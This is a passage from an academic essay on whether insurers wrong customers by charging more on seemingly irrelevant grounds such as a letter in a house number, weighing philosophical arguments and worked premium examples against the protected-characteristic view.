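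The Swedish philosopher Lena Halldenius (2005) made a similar idea part of the definition of discrimination in *Dissecting “Discrimination”*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes this approach as follows: treating someone worse because of any trait that is irrelevant to the decision-maker's goal is discrimination. A restaurant owner who wants to make a profit has reason to serve everyone who can pay, so turning a customer away for being a Scorpio is discrimination, just as turning one away because of race would be.

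On this view, the man at 83A can complain even if ethnicity and sex aren't involved, but relevance depends on the decision-maker's own goal. If the insurer wants to forecast claims, his complaint succeeds only if the letter in his address doesn't help it do so.

### Cousins, coins and racist customers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several cases in which decisions rest on irrelevant grounds but do not seem discriminatory. In one, an employer hires a relative over a better applicant. Being related to the boss is irrelevant to whether someone can do the job, but it would be odd to say that the boss discriminates against everyone outside the family. In another, an employer flips a coin to choose between applicants. The result has nothing to do with anyone's ability, but "discrimination" again seems the wrong word.

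These examples show that people use "discrimination" for something narrower than treatment on irrelevant grounds, but they don't show that the grounds were relevant. The applicant who lost to the boss's cousin can still complain that family ties have nothing to do with the job, and most people would understand the complaint. The boss could answer that the purpose was to keep the business in the family, which would make the cousin the best candidate. So even in this example, family ties are irrelevant only if we take the purpose to be hiring someone qualified.

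The coin is a better comparison for the house number, because both seem equally senseless. An employer who can't choose between two good applicants has a reason to flip a coin, since it gives them the same chance. The letter in a house number offers no such chance, because it was fixed when the street was numbered. The man at 83A therefore pays more every year with every insurer that uses the letter. If an insurer drew lots each year to decide who paid the extra €105, customers would probably find that even more ridiculous, but he could expect to be spared in some years.

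The most damaging counterexample to the purpose view is a restaurant owner who wants to make a profit and knows that racist customers will stay away if he hires staff of a certain race. Race is relevant to his goal, but refusing to hire someone because of it still seems discriminatory.

Something similar could happen in insurance. Suppose that repair shops overcharge customers with a foreign accent, so that these customers' claims cost the insurer more. The accent predicts higher costs and helps to cause them. Few people would think this gives the insurer a good reason to charge these customers more, since they would be paying for the repair shops' prejudice. A fact can thus have both predictive and causal relevance and still be a bad reason for a decision.

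A waiter's job includes pleasing customers, which is why friendliness counts as a qualification. The owner's critic therefore can't defend the purpose view by saying that a waiter is hired only to get food to the table, which has nothing to do with race. The critic has to explain why a customer's wish for a friendly waiter matters and a wish for a white one doesn't. The obvious explanation is that the wish for a white waiter is unjust, but that explanation requires a moral standard as well as a purpose.

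Williams gives an example of a relevant criterion that still produces an unfair result. In an imaginary society, prestigious warriors used to come only from wealthy families. Reformers open the position to everyone and select candidates by a test of strength, which warriors need. The wealthy still win nearly every place because the poor are undernourished. Strength is relevant in all three senses, but Williams thinks the society has still failed to offer equal opportunity because it could do something about the hunger. Life insurance discounts for customers who exercise a lot could raise the same objection if factory workers have no time to run.

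### Three purposes for one premium

Under the purpose view, we can't tell whether a ground is relevant until someone says what the decision is for. A car insurance premium could have at least three purposes: to match the claims the insurer expects, to make people pay for careless driving, or to earn as much money as possible. The table shows how the choice of purpose changes what counts as relevant.

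| Fact about the customer | To match expected claims | To charge for careless driving | To earn as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in the house number | Relevant if it predicts claims | Irrelevant | Relevant if it predicts claims or willingness to pay |
| Accident that was the customer's fault | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Accident that someone else caused | Relevant if it predicts claims | Irrelevant | Relevant if it predicts claims or willingness to pay |
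| Never compares prices | Irrelevant unless it predicts claims | Irrelevant | Relevant |

If the purpose is to earn as much as possible, almost anything can be relevant, including the fact that an elderly customer never looks for a better offer. An insurer that relied on this purpose could not defend the letter by calling it relevant, because any fact that raised its profits would be relevant too.

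Charging for careless driving fits the intuition that an accident is a better ground than a letter. Insurers have appealed to carelessness themselves, telling American legislators that people with bad credit are careless. But charging only for carelessness would rule out many grounds that seem acceptable. A new driver who does everything right is still inexperienced, and a heavy car does more damage however carefully its owner drives. Insurers would also need another way to pay for the accidents careful people have.

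Insurers usually say that their purpose is to match expected claims, which sounds neutral but could mean two things. The first is that an insurer must collect enough from all its customers together to pay their claims. It doesn't need the letter for this, since a single price for everyone could bring in the same total. The second is that each group should also pay its own share, and only this requires the letter. To defend it, the insurer has to appeal to actuarial fairness or competition, and a customer can accept that claims must be paid without accepting either as a good reason to charge him more.

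In *Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen describes a general problem with defining relevance. If the decision-maker determines what is relevant, nearly anything can be. A moral standard would need independent support, and it might do no more than separate permissible from impermissible treatment. In that case, calling the letter irrelevant would only mean that the insurer shouldn't use it, and wouldn't explain why.

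Thomsen also discusses an example from Halldenius in which the decision-maker makes a ground relevant. A factory owner installs new assembly belts that raise productivity somewhat but can only be operated by people at least 175 centimetres tall. He then fires everyone shorter. Thomsen calculates that, with average heights of 180 centimetres for men and 165 for women, about 24 per cent of men and 92 per cent of women would be too short. Height is relevant to working at these belts, but only because the owner chose to install them. Similarly, the letter helps the insurer's forecast because the insurer chose an application form that doesn't ask about parking.

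A decision can also have several legitimate purposes at once. Lawrence Blum, in *“I’m Not a Racist, But…”*, gives the example of a selective university, which may want to pass on knowledge, train leaders and prepare citizens for democracy. Scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, are little help in predicting whether an applicant will become an engaged citizen, and Blum adds that they are not particularly good at predicting academic success after the first year either. An admissions office that treats them as the obvious measure of merit has favoured one purpose without saying so. Blum concludes that anyone who alleges discrimination on irrelevant grounds must be ready to defend an account of the institution's goals. It is fair to ask the same of an insurer that says its criteria are relevant.

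### Standing in one sphere and price in another

In Thomsen's dilemma, the purpose comes from either the decision-maker or morality. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer offers another possibility, that it comes from the society that shares the good being distributed. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that we can't decide how to distribute a good until we know what it means to the people who make and use it. Medical care, political office and punishment have different meanings, so each has its own proper grounds for distributing it.

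Walzer concludes from this that injustice often arises when people use one good to take control of another, a complaint close to the one about irrelevant criteria. In his view, a person's standing in one sphere of life should not decide what they get in another. In a 1983 letter to The New York Review of Books, he lists examples such as wealthy people buying offices and punishment falling on the poor rather than the guilty.

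Walzer's complaint plausibly applies to credit scores in car insurance, because they let a person's standing as a borrower affect the price he pays as a driver. Kiviat's respondents seem to have separated borrowing from driving in a similar way, since far more of them accepted credit scores in lending than in car insurance. Evidence that the scores predict claims would not fully answer Walzer, who would object to rich people buying seats in parliament even if they knew more about public finance on average.

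The argument fits the house-number letter less well, since living at 83A does not give someone standing in any sphere. It would apply if the letter mainly picked out people in cheap, subdivided houses, because their position in the housing market would then affect their insurance. Even so, people buy car insurance, so it is not obvious that money and its consequences should be kept out of it. Walzer argues for distributing medical care more equally partly because Americans already pay for some of it out of communal resources. Drivers, by contrast, pay for their own insurance, although many countries require them to have it, which makes it less of an ordinary purchase.

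Ronald Dworkin, replying to Walzer in the same issue, argued that shared meanings fail to give an answer exactly when people need one. Americans have some public programmes of medical care, but the rich have always been able to buy better treatment. One could read this record as a commitment to the market with a few lapses, a commitment to need with a few lapses, or a deliberate compromise between the two. The record itself doesn't show which reading is best. Dworkin thought we have to choose by asking which is most just, so we can't get our idea of justice from the record.

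Walzer had answered in advance that people who interpret a tradition differently still share it, and that some interpretations are better than others. Both men seem partly right about insurance. Most of Kiviat's respondents rejected the use of grocery purchases, so an insurer that uses them anyway is departing from what most people think a premium is for. Respondents were evenly split on a lender's use of past addresses, so there is no common understanding to appeal to. Someone who wants to forbid it has to give a reason the other side could accept, and can't simply call the criterion irrelevant.

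### If the customer is mistaken about the link

The criteria are described as "seemingly" irrelevant because a customer may be wrong to think they don't matter. For example, a driver may not realise that her car's colour makes it hard for others to see, so the colour helps to cause accidents as well as predict them.

Blum argues that the injustice of using an irrelevant characteristic doesn't depend on the motives or beliefs of the person who uses it. An employer who rejects an applicant on an irrelevant ground treats her unfairly even if he honestly thinks it relevant. The same reasoning should apply to the beliefs of an insurance customer. If the colour of her car is relevant, it is relevant even if she doesn't see why, and her complaint that the insurer used a senseless criterion is mistaken.

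She may still complain that the insurer didn't tell her the car's colour mattered. If she had known when she bought the car, she could have chosen another colour, paid less and been safer. This complaint is strongest when the customer could have acted on the information. An older driver couldn't act on an explanation of why age matters, though he might still like to have one.

Customers also have a reason to ask for evidence, even when the criterion turns out to be relevant after all. An insurer that has tested hundreds of facts may be basing its prices on a coincidence. In that case the criterion is irrelevant in every sense and, if Blum is right, the insurer's good faith doesn't make it fair. A customer can reasonably doubt the link until someone shows him that it holds up in later claims.

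A person can accept any amount of evidence that a criterion is predictive and still object that it is not normatively relevant. A rich person who pays more for life insurance because he lives in a poor neighbourhood may accept that postal code is linked to life expectancy. He thinks his neighbours' incomes are a bad reason to raise his premium, and a better forecast would not show that he is wrong.

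A driver at 83A who has a garage can likewise accept the link and still object that the insurer never asked about parking. The strength of this complaint depends largely on what it would cost to ask and to check the answer. In the parking example, he pays €80 a year too much. If a check costs €200, relying on the letter may be the best an insurer can do for a customer who might leave after a year. If it costs €10, he could pay for it himself and still save €70 in the first year, and the insurer would need some other reason to refuse.

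## Is it wrong to treat someone worse on an irrelevant ground?

The hardest case is a criterion that predicts claims and has no link with ethnicity, sex or any other protected characteristic. Suppose that the letter in a house number is such a criterion. In the parking example, the driver at 83A pays €240, although his expected cost is only €160 because he keeps his car in a garage. He still objects, and philosophers have developed several arguments he could use. The problem with most of them is that a driver who pays more after an accident could use them too.

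### Arbitrary decisions

He might call the surcharge arbitrary. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a decision does not wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. They write mainly about employers and lenders, such as a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces, but they think the argument applies more widely.

"Arbitrary" could mean unpredictable. An unpredictable employer may wrong applicants who relied on the criteria in a job advertisement, but that wrong is closer to a broken promise. The word could also mean that no rule governs the decision, which is rarely true of a computer program. Or it could mean that the decision is unreasonable because it is bad for the public, the applicant or the decision-maker. If lenders had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, breaking it would be wrong whether or not the decision was arbitrary. Creel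 and Hellman conclude that a complaint of arbitrariness must be that the lender's method serves the lender's own aims badly.

The rejected borrower's complaint is odd because she is telling the lender that it has a duty to her to make more money. Creel and Hellman see no general duty to pursue one's own goals efficiently. The borrower also cannot rely on a single mistake, because every method makes some. She would have to show that the evidence favoured another method overall.

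The letter is not arbitrary by this definition, because it helps the insurer forecast claims. A birth month that matched past claims by chance might be arbitrary, but that alone would not give customers grounds to complain. This seems too lenient on the insurer. Creel and Hellman accept that people should consider others' interests, and charging someone more for no good reason looks like a failure to do so.

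Pinto (2021) argues in *Arbitrariness as Discrimination* that drawing arbitrary distinctions between people wrongs them. She calls a distinction arbitrary if it does nothing to serve the purpose of distributing the good and the person who draws it has no acceptable justification. Such a distinction shows no respect for people's autonomy because it ignores relevant differences in their abilities and needs. In one of her examples, a senior lawyer recommends interns for jobs according to how late they stay at the office, because his parents taught him that people who stay late make the best employees. Pinto thinks he wrongs an intern who works quickly and goes home, even if the intern belongs to no disadvantaged group.

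Pinto, following the legal scholar Mark Kelman, argues that the freedom to make silly choices matters a great deal when someone chooses a partner or a prom date, but much less in impersonal dealings over jobs and services. Insurance is clearly impersonal, so this freedom is a weaker defence for insurers who treat customers worse on irrelevant grounds.

However, Pinto makes an exception for reliable proxies. A minimum driving age excludes some sixteen-year-olds who would drive safely, but she does not count this as discrimination, because looking for a strong correlation is an attempt to respect people's relevant differences. It is doubtful whether the letter is reliable enough. It distinguishes groups with claim rates of 6 and 5 per cent, and half the drivers who pay more because of it have a garage. But an accident record might not be reliable enough either, since a quarter of the drivers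 who had an accident in the earlier example were careful.

Pinto's point about alternatives is more useful here. Someone hiring a babysitter may go by whether the candidates have children if she knows nothing else about them, but her choice is arbitrary if they have sent references and she does not read them. Similarly, an insurer might be justified in using the letter as long as it cannot easily ask about parking. Pinto requires only a minimal effort to find a better criterion, so the insurer would not have to pay for an expensive check.

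The two views differ most clearly over charging loyal customers higher margins. This practice serves the insurer's aims well, so Creel and Hellman would not call it arbitrary. Pinto probably would, because she does not accept self-interest as a justification. One of her examples is a dean who turns down an excellent scholar because the younger staff fear the hire would raise the standard for tenure.

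### One rule across a market

Creel and Hellman see a moral problem when many firms use the same rule. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If they all use the same program, the chance is 1 in 10. The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared program they all wrongly reject the same people.

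Competition between software companies may not prevent this, because programs trained on the same data often learn the same accidental patterns. Creel and Hellman mention image classifiers that relied so heavily on backgrounds that they mistook a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. They also show how equally accurate programs can fail different people, using the example of an employer with 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One program misses only Juan, and another misses only Alice. Both are right about the other 999 people, so an employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. But if every employer buys the first program, Juan never gets an interview.

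In their view, shutting someone out of work or credit across a whole market requires a justification, because it limits what that person can do in life. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and a rule that predicts well is justified only by serving the firm, which may not be enough when the harm is severe. The argument therefore applies to relevant grounds too. Someone rejected by every bank because of an old bankruptcy is as shut out of credit as someone rejected by every bank because of an email address.

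This argument is weaker for the driver at 83A, because only three of the 31 insurers in Consumentenbond's comparison used the letter, and they charged more rather than turning people away. The general postcode is a more serious case, since 17 of the insurers used it. Creel and Hellman add that the concern is smaller when the good is less important. Some people need car insurance to get to work, though, even if it may seem minor compared with a job.

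### Being judged as a member of a group

The driver could also complain that the insurer judged him by his address rather than as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen discuss this idea using the example of Parker, a head of admissions who discards Muhammad's college application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Many philosophers would say that Parker wrongs Muhammad by treating him as a mere member of a group.

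The obvious reply is that every forecast relies on groups. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch (2022) defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from a group they can be assigned to. A surcharge after an accident fits this definition, just as a surcharge for an address does. In the earlier example, drivers who had an accident were 28 per cent more likely than the others to have one the next year, while the difference for the letter was 20 per cent.

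Evidence that seems personal can be just as statistical. In *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, Liu and Liang (2020) consider someone who calls another person "sweetie". We infer that the two are in a relationship, but presumably only because people who use such words usually are. Liu and Liang raise this as a challenge to the idea of respecting individuality, then defend the idea.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that people have to generalise. He thinks treating people as individuals means respecting a morally important property of persons, which he explains in terms of autonomy. As Munch and Knudsen apply this view, Parker goes wrong by ignoring that Muhammad can choose how to behave. They quote the philosopher David Wasserman, who objects to reasoning that ignores a person's capacity "to diverge from his associates or from his past". But if ignoring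 someone's capacity to diverge from his past is disrespectful, using accident records is suspect too.

It is also unclear that the insurer denies anyone's autonomy. Parker treats group membership as decisive evidence of how Muhammad might act, whereas the insurer only raises its estimate of the probability of a claim from 5 to 6 per cent. In the parking example, the extra claims do not even reflect how people drive. Munch and Knudsen prefer the view that treating people as individuals means taking notice of their agency, their capacity to act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. They mention random groups, such as people with the same shoe size, whose shared feature has nothing to do with how they act. People with a letter in their address seem to be such a group. The insurer therefore takes no notice of drivers' agency when it charges them more for the letter, but the same is true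 when it charges more for a heavy car or for living where hailstorms are common, because insurers have to price events as well as behaviour.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account helps the driver more. As Munch and Knudsen report it, we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available. An insurer fails this test if it could easily ask about parking but does not. Eidelson objects that the account reduces a particular way of wronging someone to a general duty to be careful with evidence. The driver may not mind, since he is complaining about that lack of care.

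He may object to the consequences, though. If the insurer should use all the relevant information it can reasonably get, it may have to ask how many hours he sleeps and put a tracker in his car. Customers would get prices that fit them better, but they would lose privacy. An insurer that wanted to use more data could cite this argument.

### Choice and desert

Many people think it unfair to pay more because of something they did not choose. Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to discriminate*, discuss three principles based on choice, two of which they take from Lippert-Rasmussen. The choice principle is that nobody should be worse off because of something that does not reflect their own choices. The other people's choice principle is that nobody should be worse off because of what others choose. The worthy choice principle is that nobody should be worse off for making a morally admirable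 choice, such as moving to a dangerous neighbourhood to help the people there. They treat all three as reasons that other reasons can outweigh.

To see how the first two differ, suppose a life insurer charges more to people who buy football outfits, because many of them are fans who drink heavily and get hurt in riots. One customer doesn't drink and buys the clothes because he likes how they look. He chose to buy them, but he pays more because of what the fans do. A smoker, by contrast, pays more for a choice that raises his own risk, whatever other smokers do. The table applies the same two questions to three common criteria in car insurance.

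| Criterion | Did the customer choose it? | Does the customer pay for what others in the class do? |
|---|---|---|
| Postal code | Partly, within what they can afford | Yes, if neighbours drive carelessly; no, if the local roads are dangerous |
| Age | No | Partly, since careful young drivers pay for reckless ones |
| Car model | Usually | No for the damage a heavy car does; yes for how other owners of a sports car drive |

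Postal codes show that the other people's choice principle needs a limit. If thieves often steal cars in a street, their choices raise the risk for everyone who parks there. An insurer that could not charge for this could hardly price theft at all. The principle is more plausible when other people's choices raise only a driver's predicted risk, not his actual risk. A careful driver whose neighbours drive carelessly is no more likely to cause an accident, but his postal code raises the insurer's estimate of his risk.

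Lack of choice alone does not explain what is wrong with charging more for a letter in a house number. Age clearly fails the choice principle, yet the Dutch survey respondents rated it much fairer than the letter. One possible reason is that everyone who drives for long enough pays the young driver's price and later the old driver's, so the differences partly even out over a lifetime, whereas someone who stays at 83A pays more every year.

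A car model usually passes the choice principle, but some people choose a heavy car for admirable reasons, such as transporting a relative's wheelchair. Loi and Christen acknowledge that an insurer usually cannot find out why a customer made a choice, so the worthy choice principle would be very hard to apply.

The driver at 83A resembles the man in the football outfit. If his neighbours choose to park on the street, he pays €80 too much because of them. But a careful driver who had one unlucky accident may be overcharged by more. With a 4 per cent risk and an average claim of €4,000, her expected cost is €160. The accident puts her in a class with a 10 per cent risk, so she pays €400, which is €240 too much. If the other people's choice principle rules out pricing by the letter, it rules out the accident surcharge even more firmly. It also counts against charging everyone the same, because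 at a flat price of €204 people with garages still pay €44 for those without. To satisfy the principle completely, an insurer would have to know every customer's true risk.

Even then, customers with a low risk might not deserve their low price. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, imagines a health insurer that infers from credit card data that a customer prefers pleasure to a healthy lifestyle, when in fact no shop nearby sells healthier food. She expects that more data will also show how often a low risk comes from genes, upbringing or other circumstances that people did not choose. Some people, for example, have a garage only because they could afford a more expensive home. The driver at 83A can say that €240 does not match his risk, but he cannot say that he has earned a price of €160.

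### Being owed a reason

The driver may want an explanation more than a lower price. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations because of their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, adapt to their rules and challenge their mistakes. She argues that people need explanations to do this and that providing them is not too burdensome.

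Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm shows why the bare facts may not be enough. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants would not have known what to do with this information. Someone who loses a job opportunity because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer used it as a proxy for trustworthiness, so she cannot argue that it is a bad one. Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers should explain why they consider a fact relevant.

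An Australian government program looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal work therefore seemed to have earned money in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and many received mistaken demands for repayment. Anyone who knew the general method could see this flaw without reconstructing every calculation.

*The Right to Explanation* limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. These may include private firms that distribute important goods, though Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends into the economy. Car insurers are plausible candidates where the law requires drivers to be insured, while an online shop that offers to let customers pay later is a much weaker candidate.

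This right would give the driver at 83A less than he may hope for. The insurer could satisfy it by telling him that it charges more for addresses with a letter because drivers there have claimed more, and that it wants each group to cover its own costs. Vredenburgh says explicitly that the explanation need not be a public justification, which would have to give reasons that all citizens should find reasonable. Her argument therefore counts against SNS Reaal's refusal to explain its prices, but not against the prices themselves.

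Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt even this much, arguing that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. In insurance, for example, a regulator with access to later claims could test the letter much better than the driver could, but that test would not tell him how to get a lower price. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus on how a firm decides rather than what it tells people. They argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate them. The driver could say that an insurer that never looked into his parking has not properly considered him.

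He can go further and ask for a reason he could accept. Vredenburgh judges the burdens of her proposed right by a contractualist standard, under which a rule must be justifiable to each person. The same standard can apply to the insurer's use of the letter. If one driver in ten has a lettered address and the insurer ignores the letter, everyone pays €204. If it uses the letter, he pays €36 more and each of the other nine pays €4 less. The changes cancel out, but a contractualist compares individual objections rather than totals, and the lettered driver's objection is by far the largest.

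An accident surcharge shifts costs in a similar way. Compared with a flat price, each of the 80 drivers who had an accident pays €80 more, and each of the other 920 saves about €7. But the insurer can give those 80 drivers a further reason for charging them more. The surcharge encourages everyone to drive carefully, and people who do so are less likely to have to pay it. A surcharge for the letter prevents no accidents, and nobody can avoid it by driving well. This seems to be the best moral reason for treating the two surcharges differently, and it holds even though both judge people by a group.

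### The case for charging by risk

The other nine drivers might answer that the €4 is theirs. If the insurer knows that drivers with a letter cost €240 on average and charges them only €204, it makes the others pay the difference without asking them. Some of them may be poorer than the people they subsidise. Under actuarial fairness, this arrangement is unfair. As Loi and Christen note, insurers use "unfair discrimination" to mean treating people with equal risks differently, so they see nothing unfair in charging more for a higher risk.

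Ignoring risk can also make insurance unaffordable or unavailable. Loi and Christen describe a life insurer that charges everyone the same. The product appeals more to unhealthy men than to healthy women, so the average customer costs more to insure and the insurer has to raise its price. The increase drives away more healthy people, and the price goes up again. Economists call this adverse selection. In the worst case, only the highest-risk people remain, and the insurer may no longer be able to cover them.

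Someone who cares mainly about equality also has a reason to avoid a single price for everyone if it would make the insurance scheme collapse. In another of Loi and Christen's examples, poor villagers live in an earthquake zone and richer people live in safe cities. Charging the villagers more for home insurance increases inequality at first. But if the scheme collapsed, they would have no insurance, and an earthquake would leave them much poorer still. They are better off with expensive insurance, as long as they can afford it.

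Prices can also encourage people to reduce their risks. Loi and Christen imagine a country that bans insurers from rewarding healthy behaviour. The ban doubles prices for everyone except the least fit customers, who pay 10 per cent less. Those customers are mostly poor, but the saving hardly improves their lives. Even someone who gives priority to the worst off could reject the ban.

These are good arguments for accurate pricing in general, but they give little support to pricing by the letter in an address. Customers leave a pool because they know their risk is low. They do not connect a seemingly irrelevant criterion with their risk, so drivers without a letter have no particular reason to go uninsured. A rival could still attract them with a lower price, but a rule that applied to every insurer would prevent that. Loi and Christen say that incentives work only if customers can control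 the risk and know how to respond. Drivers cannot reduce accidents by removing the letter from their address.

This leaves the subsidy, which the letter reduces surprisingly little. The table applies the parking example to 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom have a letter in their address. The last column gives the total that drivers with garages pay above their expected cost.

| Price based on | Letter, garage | Letter, street | No letter, garage | No letter, street | Total overpaid |
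|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | €204 | €204 | €204 | €204 | €31,900 |
| The letter | €240 | €240 | €200 | €200 | €31,000 |
| Parking | €160 | €320 | €160 | €320 | €0 |

Using the letter removes less than 3 per cent of the subsidy. It also gives a discount to the 225 drivers who park on the street at an address without a letter, although they already pay far less than they cost. An insurer that wants each customer to pay for their own risk should therefore ask customers where they park. A stronger proxy would remove more of the subsidy, so this objection doesn't apply to every crude criterion. But an insurer that uses the subsidy to justify a criterion should be able to show how much of the subsidy it removes.

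### Is it unfair to subsidise other drivers?

Compared with a flat price, pricing by parking removes the subsidy but raises the premium for people without a garage from €204 to €320, and some of them cannot afford a garage. Whether this is an improvement depends on what insurance is for. Herzog uses the philosopher Martin O'Neill's distinction between mutual insurance, in which people contribute according to the risk they bring to the pool, and solidaristic insurance, in which they contribute regardless of their risk. A subsidy from low-risk to high-risk customers is a defect in mutual insurance but the purpose of solidaristic insurance.

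All insurance moves money from people who turn out to be lucky to people who turn out to be unlucky. Supporters of solidarity extend this to the luck of having a high or low risk. If people did not earn their low risk, they cannot complain that a shared price takes away something they deserve. This is a good reply to an argument from desert, but the nine drivers can object without one by saying that they agreed to insure their own cars and not to help pay for someone else's.

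Solidarity is easiest to defend for basic needs. Herzog's example is basic health care, which society may have a duty to provide. She worries that insurers will move towards mutual pricing simply because big data make it possible, before anyone has decided which risks people should share. Loi and Christen think it hard to justify forcing low-risk people to subsidise insurance that does not meet a basic need. Compulsory car insurance is somewhere in between. The law stops low-risk drivers from leaving the market, so a shared price would not make it collapse. But car insurance is compulsory in order to protect accident victims, and that does not require all drivers to pay the same price.

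A shared price is also a crude way to help people, because it benefits those with a high risk whether they are rich or poor. Ignoring the letter in an address moves money to people who need it if lettered addresses are mostly cheap flats, but does the opposite if they are mostly expensive apartments in converted canal houses.

Loi and Christen suggest two ways of deciding without agreement on which moral theory is right, a question they do not try to settle. In one, the insurer estimates how likely each moral principle is to be correct, scores each pricing model under each principle, and adds up the weighted scores. In their invented example about sex, the most accurate model scores −81, a very inaccurate one without indirect discrimination scores 0, and a compromise scores 7. But 70 of the points against the accurate model, and 35 of those against the compromise, come from a principle about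 injustice towards a group, which does not apply in the case of the letter. Without that principle, the scores are −11, 0 and 42. The compromise still scores highest, though the numbers are guesses and other guesses could change the result.

In the other approach, the insurer replaces its most accurate model only if the new one increases total welfare, helps the worst off, reduces inequality and can survive in the market. People with quite different moral views could then support the change. Dropping the letter might meet these conditions if people at lettered addresses were poorer, since €36 probably matters more to them than €4 does to each of the others, but it would not if they were richer.

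### What remains without the surcharge

To find out whether a ground is wrong in itself, it helps to imagine cases where using it harms nobody. *Harmless Discrimination* does this for racial discrimination. In one example, Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects dark-skinned applicants out of prejudice but secretly arranges extra places for them at Oxford, which they like just as much. In another, a racist votes against a job candidate whom the other voters have already agreed to appoint. Neither does any harm, but the paper argues that both act wrongly, partly because of how they deliberate.

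Suppose the insurer puts the driver at 83A in a separate class because of the letter in his address, but an unrelated discount brings his price back to €204. He then seems to have no serious complaint left. In a later book, Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because it shows disrespect for someone's personhood. Helen's decisions plainly show such disrespect, but an insurer that has noticed a correlation need not think less of people with a letter in their address.

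The arguments about control, uniform rules and contractualist justification all depend on what the decision costs the driver, so they no longer apply once the surcharge is gone. Vredenburgh's argument is about secrecy and would apply equally to a relevant criterion that the insurer refused to explain. Pinto's argument and Lippert-Rasmussen's account of individuality do count against the ground itself, because they concern the evidence on which people base a decision. But they apply mainly when a criterion predicts nothing or when the insurer ignores better evidence it could easily get. If the letter predicts claims and no better evidence is available, they do little to support the driver's complaint.

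The ground for a surcharge still matters because it affects how well the insurer can justify the surcharge. The driver at 83A pays €36 more than he would under a flat price, but the insurer cannot show that this leads to fewer accidents or a noticeably smaller subsidy. It also could have asked him where he parks. His complaint is therefore reasonable, though modest.

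## How does this objection differ from one about protected characteristics?

If most people with a letter in their address belonged to one ethnic minority, the driver at 83A would have a more serious complaint, even though his premium would be the same. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius invented two cases that separate this complaint from the one about irrelevance. In both, an electricity company applies the same rule, and only the make-up of the affected group differs.

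### Two groups of electricity customers

The company finds that payment trouble correlates with the combination of driving a certain model of car, living in a certain postal code, and being born between 1981 and 1987. Over the past five years, 5 per cent of the people who fit this description disappeared and left debts, which averaged €1,000. The company now asks everyone who fits the description for a €1,000 deposit, while it asks their neighbours, who left no bad debts, for €100.

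In the first version, 90 per cent of the people in the high-deposit group have dark skin, and 95 per cent of their neighbours outside the group are white. The company does not know this. In the second version, the group has the same ethnic mix and the same share of women as the whole country, so membership does not indicate a person's ethnicity or sex.

The degree of inequality in the first version depends on the size of the group, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not specify. Suppose the neighbourhood has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom fit the description, and everyone without dark skin is white.

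| Customers | Number | Asked for €1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, dark skin | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| First version, white | 865 | 10 | 1% |
| Second version, everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If the whole neighbourhood in the second version has the country's ethnic mix, the 10 per cent applies to every ethnicity.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that the second version is far-fetched. They also say that the group's age composition matches the country's, which is impossible if everyone in it was born within the same seven years. The example works better without the birth years, because with them a customer could still complain about her age, which is itself a protected characteristic in some settings.

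A customer in the second group can still ask what her car has to do with her electricity bill. She may have paid every bill on time, as most of the group did, and object to paying a deposit because others did not. If the group is mostly poor, the deposit also falls on people who can least afford it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a similar case, in which an American online shop charged more in rural areas, where customers had few other shops to go to. Americans in large cities are richer on average than those in the countryside, so the shop gave its lower prices to richer people, probably without intending to.

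She could also object to the size of the deposit. For every 1,000 customers in such a group, the company loses €50,000 over five years but collects €1 million in deposits. A surcharge of about €10 a year each would cover the loss. The deposit is refundable, so a reliable customer loses only the use of the money, but someone who cannot raise €1,000 gets no contract.

Customers in the first group can make all these complaints too, and they can add that the burden falls mainly on people of one ethnicity.

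This extra complaint doesn't belong to exactly the same people as the others. Ten white customers in the first group also pay the high deposit, and 45 dark-skinned customers outside it pay the low one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same puzzle with an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches. More women than men lose their jobs, but it is unclear whether the rule indirectly discriminates against a short man who is fired or a tall woman who isn't. If the complaint belongs to the minority as a whole, even the 45 who pay the low deposit share it, because the rule makes life harder for people like them. The complaint about irrelevance belongs only to the 100 customers who have to pay the high deposit, and each of them could make it alone.

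### Why some grounds are suspect

The two objections overlap, because irrelevance is among the usual reasons for protecting a characteristic. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, most non-discrimination systems presume that employers, companies and governments should distribute important goods on rational grounds, and prejudice and crude stereotypes are not rational. A second reason is to protect groups that have long suffered discrimination and still feel its effects.

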